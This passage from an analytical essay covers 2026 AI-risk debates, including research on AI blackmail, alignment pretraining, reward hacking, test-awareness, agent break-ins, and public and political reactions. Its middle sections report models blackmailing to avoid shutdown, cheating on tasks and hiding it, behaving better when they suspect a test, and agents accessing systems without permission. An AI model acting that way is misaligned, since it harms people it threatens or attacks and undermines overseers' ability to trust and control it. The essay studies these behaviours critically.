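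Training on good examples alone did much less. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user facing a moral dilemma, worked about as well. This is encouraging because advising a person is so different from the test that the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it.

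None of these experiments shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Stories about well-behaved AIs could have improved a model whose bad behaviour came from somewhere else, such as accounts of human blackmailers. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without science fiction for comparison, and they don't know which feature of their stories made the difference. The explanation fits their results, but the part about science fiction remains a hypothesis.

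Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less impressive than they look, because Anthropic had trained both models on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

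Models trained after newspapers described Anthropic's blackmail study may also have encountered the scenario in training. This was not possible for the models Kutasov and colleagues experimented on, because their pre-training ended before Anthropic published the study. Anthropic says that its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own, and that the methods may stop working as models become more capable. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described newer kinds of failure in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a change to a program.

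### Training models with different stories about AI

A better test of cause is to train several models from scratch, changing only the material about AI in their training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four language models of 6.9 billion weights each, far smaller than the leading systems. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

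The researchers then presented each model with thousands of short dilemmas, each with two possible actions, one harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. In one dilemma, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to itself. The dilemmas were divided into two groups, and the invented documents covered situations from only the first.

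| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, first group | Harmful choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled what went into the training text, so this is evidence of causation. It supports what they call "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which writing about dangerous AI makes later AI more dangerous. They take the term from Alexander Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorem.

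The bad examples had a weak effect, however. A model that picked answers at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent only removed a slight preference for good behaviour. There was no such effect on the second group of dilemmas. The good examples had a much larger effect, which appeared in both groups.

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the pre-training text, including news and technical writing as well as fiction, so the harm can't be traced to films or novels in particular. In separate preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents merely discussing whether Claude cheats could increase or decrease a model's cheating, so plain description may be enough to change a model's behaviour.

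Later training weakened these effects without removing them. All four models went through the same post-training and were then tested with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, and the one given extra good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. In other versions, adding the bad examples only near the end of pre-training left the model worse even after post-training.

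For people who write warnings about AI, the study suggests that deleting their warnings from the training text would help less than adding accounts of AIs that face the same temptations and refuse. But the results come from one training run for each version, because a run took about 20,000 hours of chip time. The dilemmas also measure which answer a small model picks, which may not match what a capable agent does when it has access to an email account.

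### Reasoning or role-play?

The blackmail results have two competing explanations. The first is that the model has a goal, works out that it can't achieve the goal after a shutdown, and looks for a way to prevent the shutdown. The models' written reasoning often follows these steps, and GPT-4.1's drop from 80 per cent to zero fits this explanation well. The second is that the model is continuing a familiar story in which a cornered AI fights back. The effect of changing the name fits this explanation better, as does Claude Opus 4's resistance to a successor that shared its goals.

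A model's written reasoning can't show which reading is right, since a model playing the role of a scheming AI would write a scheming AI's thoughts. Both readings may be partly right, because a model could learn the goal of surviving from stories and then use real planning ability to pursue it.

An experiment could distinguish between these readings by using a scenario in which following the plot and pursuing the goal would require opposite actions. The table shows what each reading predicts for two imaginary tests.

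| Situation | The model reasons from its goal | The model continues a story |
|---|---|---|
| A dull office with no villain or deadline, where staying in service would help the goal | It resists replacement | It accepts replacement |
| A thriller with a secret and a countdown, where a better successor has the same goal | It accepts replacement | It resists replacement |

Researchers would run both tests on two models that are identical except that one was trained without stories or discussion about AI. Removing the stories should make little difference if the behaviour comes from reasoning, but resistance in the thriller should mostly disappear if it comes from the stories. The models would have to be capable enough to plan and use tools, which Tice and colleagues' models were not. Even this design would not fully separate the two explanations, because a model can also learn to fight for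 survival from stories about people.

The Next Web (2026) points out that blackmail harms the victim just as much if the AI was only playing a part. An executive who receives a threat still has to deal with it, and an AI that acts out a takeover with real tools still causes damage.

The difference matters more for forecasts, because better training text may largely fix the behaviour if it comes mostly from stories. If it comes from reasoning, it could get worse as models become better at planning, which is what the extinction argument predicts.

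### Cheating and pleasing the grader

Some of the behaviour that worries developers probably has little to do with fiction. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a high score for whatever the scoring system accepts, including tricks. Researchers call this kind of cheating "reward hacking". In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

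The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results from the same test. The table combines results from both sources.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
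| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates differ widely, even between two models from Google, so capable agents don't inevitably cheat often. The test's questions are private to keep them out of training data, which makes a low score more convincing. But even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that runs thousands of tasks a day would cheat regularly. The test also doesn't measure whether a model would resist shutdown.

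Cheating would be more worrying if it became a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. OpenAI calls this "reward-seeking" and notes that a model might do it for approval alone or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. The second possibility is a milder form of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour, according to InternetUA. Better stories may not fix this, since Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

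### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. Over 500 runs, it classified the situation as a test in 65 per cent and as real in 21 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It chose blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs it classified as tests and 55.1 per cent of those it classified as real.

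This weakens the idea that the model was simply acting out a piece of fiction, since it behaved better when it wrote that the scenario was invented. It also shows that a question can strongly change behaviour. Even if Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail every time it gave no verdict on whether the scenario was real, its overall rate would have been only about 30 per cent, far below the 86 and 96 per cent in the main experiments. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated belief may not be what drives its behaviour.

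If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, researchers could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it believes are tests and in 10 per cent of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and never mistakes real use for a test, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9 per cent, when the rate in real use is 10 per cent.

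The perfect scores of recent Claude models on the blackmail test are weaker evidence about how they behave elsewhere, especially if they recognise the scenario. Noticing that a scenario is artificial is not in itself a sign of bad intentions.

### Incidents outside the invented scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic said it had seen this kind of misaligned behaviour only in simulations. By the summer of 2026, models had affected real computer systems they had no permission to access. InternetUA reports that in July, OpenAI agents left a controlled test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

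Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the conditions differed from everyday use. Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

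OpenAI announced in late September that it had paused training of its latest models. The decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions, and in one case had posted freely available information elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to have exposed private information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

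In October OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The company could pause its training and change its rules, so people had not lost control in the sense the extinction argument requires.

The Hugging Face break-in and the faults Anthropic identified resemble what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking something that would help with their task. But people had given these agents their tasks, and the public accounts do not describe a model trying to avoid being replaced. The incidents are better evidence that a capable agent may overstep its limits to finish a job than that it has a lasting aim of its own.

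## The warnings reach a mass public, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic caused a stir by announcing, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to PBS. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The extinction argument became mainstream news in September, after a 27-year-old researcher resigned.

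### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

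Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He added that senior employees were generally the most worried, though this was his impression rather than a survey result.

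That Wednesday, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

The coverage tended to blur the differences between the three warnings. Coxon's covers the years to 2030, while Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent covers the ten years to 2036. If the risk were the same every year, that estimate would imply about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Christiano gave no probability or date. His warning depends on someone building a poorly aligned superintelligence, and it concerns the death of most people, which would not be extinction.

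Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this response with that to two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The argument had hardly changed since those posts, but most Americans had turned against new data centres in spring 2026, largely before they had heard anything about extinction.

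Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right. It is also no evidence that his readers agreed with him, because a view count only measures how often a post appeared on a screen.

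### Ten per cent and the aircraft

Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent was not unusual among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton's range starts at the same figure, and others had gone much higher. Colleagues who knew those estimates had more reason to notice Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan. Most other people didn't know them, and they heard Hubinger's from someone whose job was to make the product safe.

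Axios explained their alarm by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make them safe.

The comparison rightly puts the burden of proof on those who build the technology. Regulators make a manufacturer show that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, and they don't accept "we are very uncertain" as a reason to let it fly. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because nobody can opt out of human extinction the way a nervous passenger can choose not to fly.

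The comparison with a plane fails because a crash rate can be measured, while Hubinger's figure is a judgment about systems that nobody has built. If an airline had 1,000 flights a day and each had a one-in-ten chance of crashing, it would lose about 100 planes a day, and anyone could check the figure by the evening. Hubinger's figure also covers ten years of decisions by companies and governments, some of which could lower the risk, whereas passengers can't redesign a plane in mid-air. People who hear 10 per cent as a measured failure rate think it is more precise than it is, but they may not be overestimating the danger, since the real risk could be higher or lower.

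### Marketing, ideology or muddle?

Anthropic was weeks away from going public when Hubinger posted, and many people saw his remark as either a blunder or fear marketing. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before his first shares would have vested. His answer doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks, who spoke as Anthropic employees. But AI researchers were giving similar warnings years before the share sale, so the sale can't fully explain them. A financial motive would be a reason to check the claim, but it wouldn't make the claim false.

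The computer scientist Cal Newport blames ideology instead. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he suggests that people at these companies half-believe they are bringing about a new age that will either save the world or destroy it. He thinks the systems to worry about are agents that have hacking tools, a model with its safeguards removed, few checks on their actions and days to run without supervision. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He wants the companies to stop making the dangerous type more powerful, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue.

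Newport's remedy would probably prevent some incidents like those of the summer. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, because an agent can do AI research for days without any hacking tools. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he sees less need to address that part of the argument.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the warnings never say what the danger is. He uses a standard formula for risk:

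R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is what the hazard puts at risk, and V is how vulnerable those things are to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance of someone releasing an engineered virus that threatens 8 billion people and would kill half of them. The expected loss is 80 million lives (0.02 × 8 billion × 0.5). If AI doubles the chance of a release, the loss doubles. Better public health that halves the death rate would also halve the loss, whether a person or an AI designed the virus. Benthall therefore finds it odd that people who fear such a virus talk about AI instead of epidemiology.

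This demand for a mechanism is fair, and it works well for misuse. It is weaker against an AI with goals of its own, because such an AI could look for the hazard people had prepared for least. Benthall also argues that if a virus is possible, AI may only mean it is invented sooner. A few years could still matter a great deal if people needed that time to develop the defences he recommends.

The journalist Eoin Higgins rejects the fear more completely. Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hyster-AI* on 2 December that worries about all-powerful models escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality", although he granted that recursive self-improvement is concerning on the face of it. METR had by then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate gives the concern about faster AI research a basis in fact, though it is nowhere near proof of a coming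 takeover.

### Calls for a ban, and Trump's "hoax"

Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put in place "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026).

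The bill Sanders backed would permanently ban superintelligence and halt other "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes a milder proposal from Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

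On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". His tone had changed more than his policy, and none of these remarks shows that he had accepted the extinction argument.

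Campaigners soon criticised Anthropic, whose staff had given the warnings. On 18 November, just before the company's share sale, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, a co-founder of xAI and several Nobel laureates. They urged people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and also signed, accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improvement and push for laws requiring its competitors to stop too.

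The warnings may be sincere despite this contradiction. I. J. Good came to believe that competition would drive people to build dangerous machines, and a company may race because it expects a less careful rival to win otherwise. Aguirre takes this into account by demanding a law that binds everyone. But the institute overstates the consensus when it writes that "experts agree" that the pursuit of self-improvement will rapidly create systems people can't control, since surveys and interviews have found that the field is divided. Signing the statement also doesn't show that a person expects extinction, because the quoted demands are about corporate and political power.

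### Reporters turned from Skynet to insiders

Journalists in the 2010s illustrated this subject with pictures of the Terminator. In September 2026 they could quote named researchers and describe real break-ins. The Associated Press story carried by PBS reported Coxon's warning alongside the summer's incidents. Neither Lichtenberg's analysis nor Axios's reports on the resignation mention the Terminator or Skynet. A reader's comment below Newport's essay does mention Skynet, imagining companies hiring lawyers to prove they are not building it.

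In *What "RSI" means*, Scribner (2026) explained self-improvement to Axios readers using Good's 1965 paper, including his condition that the machine be docile, which most writers leave out. Scribner also reported critics' view that the milestone has more to do with automated coding than with impending doom.

New comparisons replaced the films. Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Newport compared agents that have hacking tools to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. The politicians' best-known phrases, such as Cruz's "scary as hell", were everyday speech. These few English-language examples are not a random sample like Obozintsev's, so they can't show how often the press as a whole mentioned Skynet.

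Coverage remained sensational even without pictures of robots. Scribner's article showed a bomb made of circuits, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, used a skull. Headlines could also make a balanced report seem one-sided. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reprints an Associated Press explainer that quotes two academics. John Thickstun of Cornell says that models have helped to build their successors for years, and that experiments in using AI to improve AI brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Fortune put Aguirre's remark in the headline and described him there as a "physics professor", mentioning only in the article itself that he runs a campaign group.

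The change from films to real incidents may matter more than the choice of pictures. Audiences knew of no real counterpart to Skynet, but after the summer of 2026 reporters could point to agents that had broken into other people's computers. These incidents make it easier to believe that AI can exceed its limits, though they did not involve a superintelligence taking over.

### Did public opinion move?

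Pollsters asked about extinction before and after the warnings, but in different words. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

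| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, as reported by Common Dreams | September 2026 | There is at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

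The rise in the table from 27 per cent in June to 63 per cent in September does not necessarily show that opinion changed, because the questions were worded differently. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could have said in June that extinction was not likely and in September that there was a moderate chance of it. Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could "potentially" happen while thinking it very improbable. Landymore's "terrified" is a poor description of people who see a moderate chance of extinction.

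The wording of policy questions made just as much difference. The polling firm Data for Progress found that 68 per cent of likely voters supported the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 per cent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Data for Progress published its result the day after Coxon resigned, so most of its interviews probably took place before his post, which suggests that many Americans already favoured a pause.

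Asking the same question twice is a better test. In March and September, Quinnipiac asked people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. In September 53 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent said more good, little changed from March. People could still have become more worried about extinction, since someone may find AI useful at work but fear what it will become.

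Liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls were about equally worried in 2023 that AI could end humanity, but they are now divided. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. Some of the change in opinion came earlier. YouGov had already found concern rising between March and June 2025, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it.

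There are some signs that concern about AI rose faster in the autumn. A YouGov report on a survey of 18 to 21 September was titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and a Reuters article of 22 September was titled *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Concern about AI in general probably did increase around the time of the warnings, but these polls can't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the break-ins, Amodei's essay or an existing trend. They also don't show how much of the new anxiety was about extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

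Worry about extinction had not made AI a leading political issue before September. In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it. Repeating both questions in the same words would show whether the warnings changed people's beliefs about extinction, how important they consider AI as an issue, or both.
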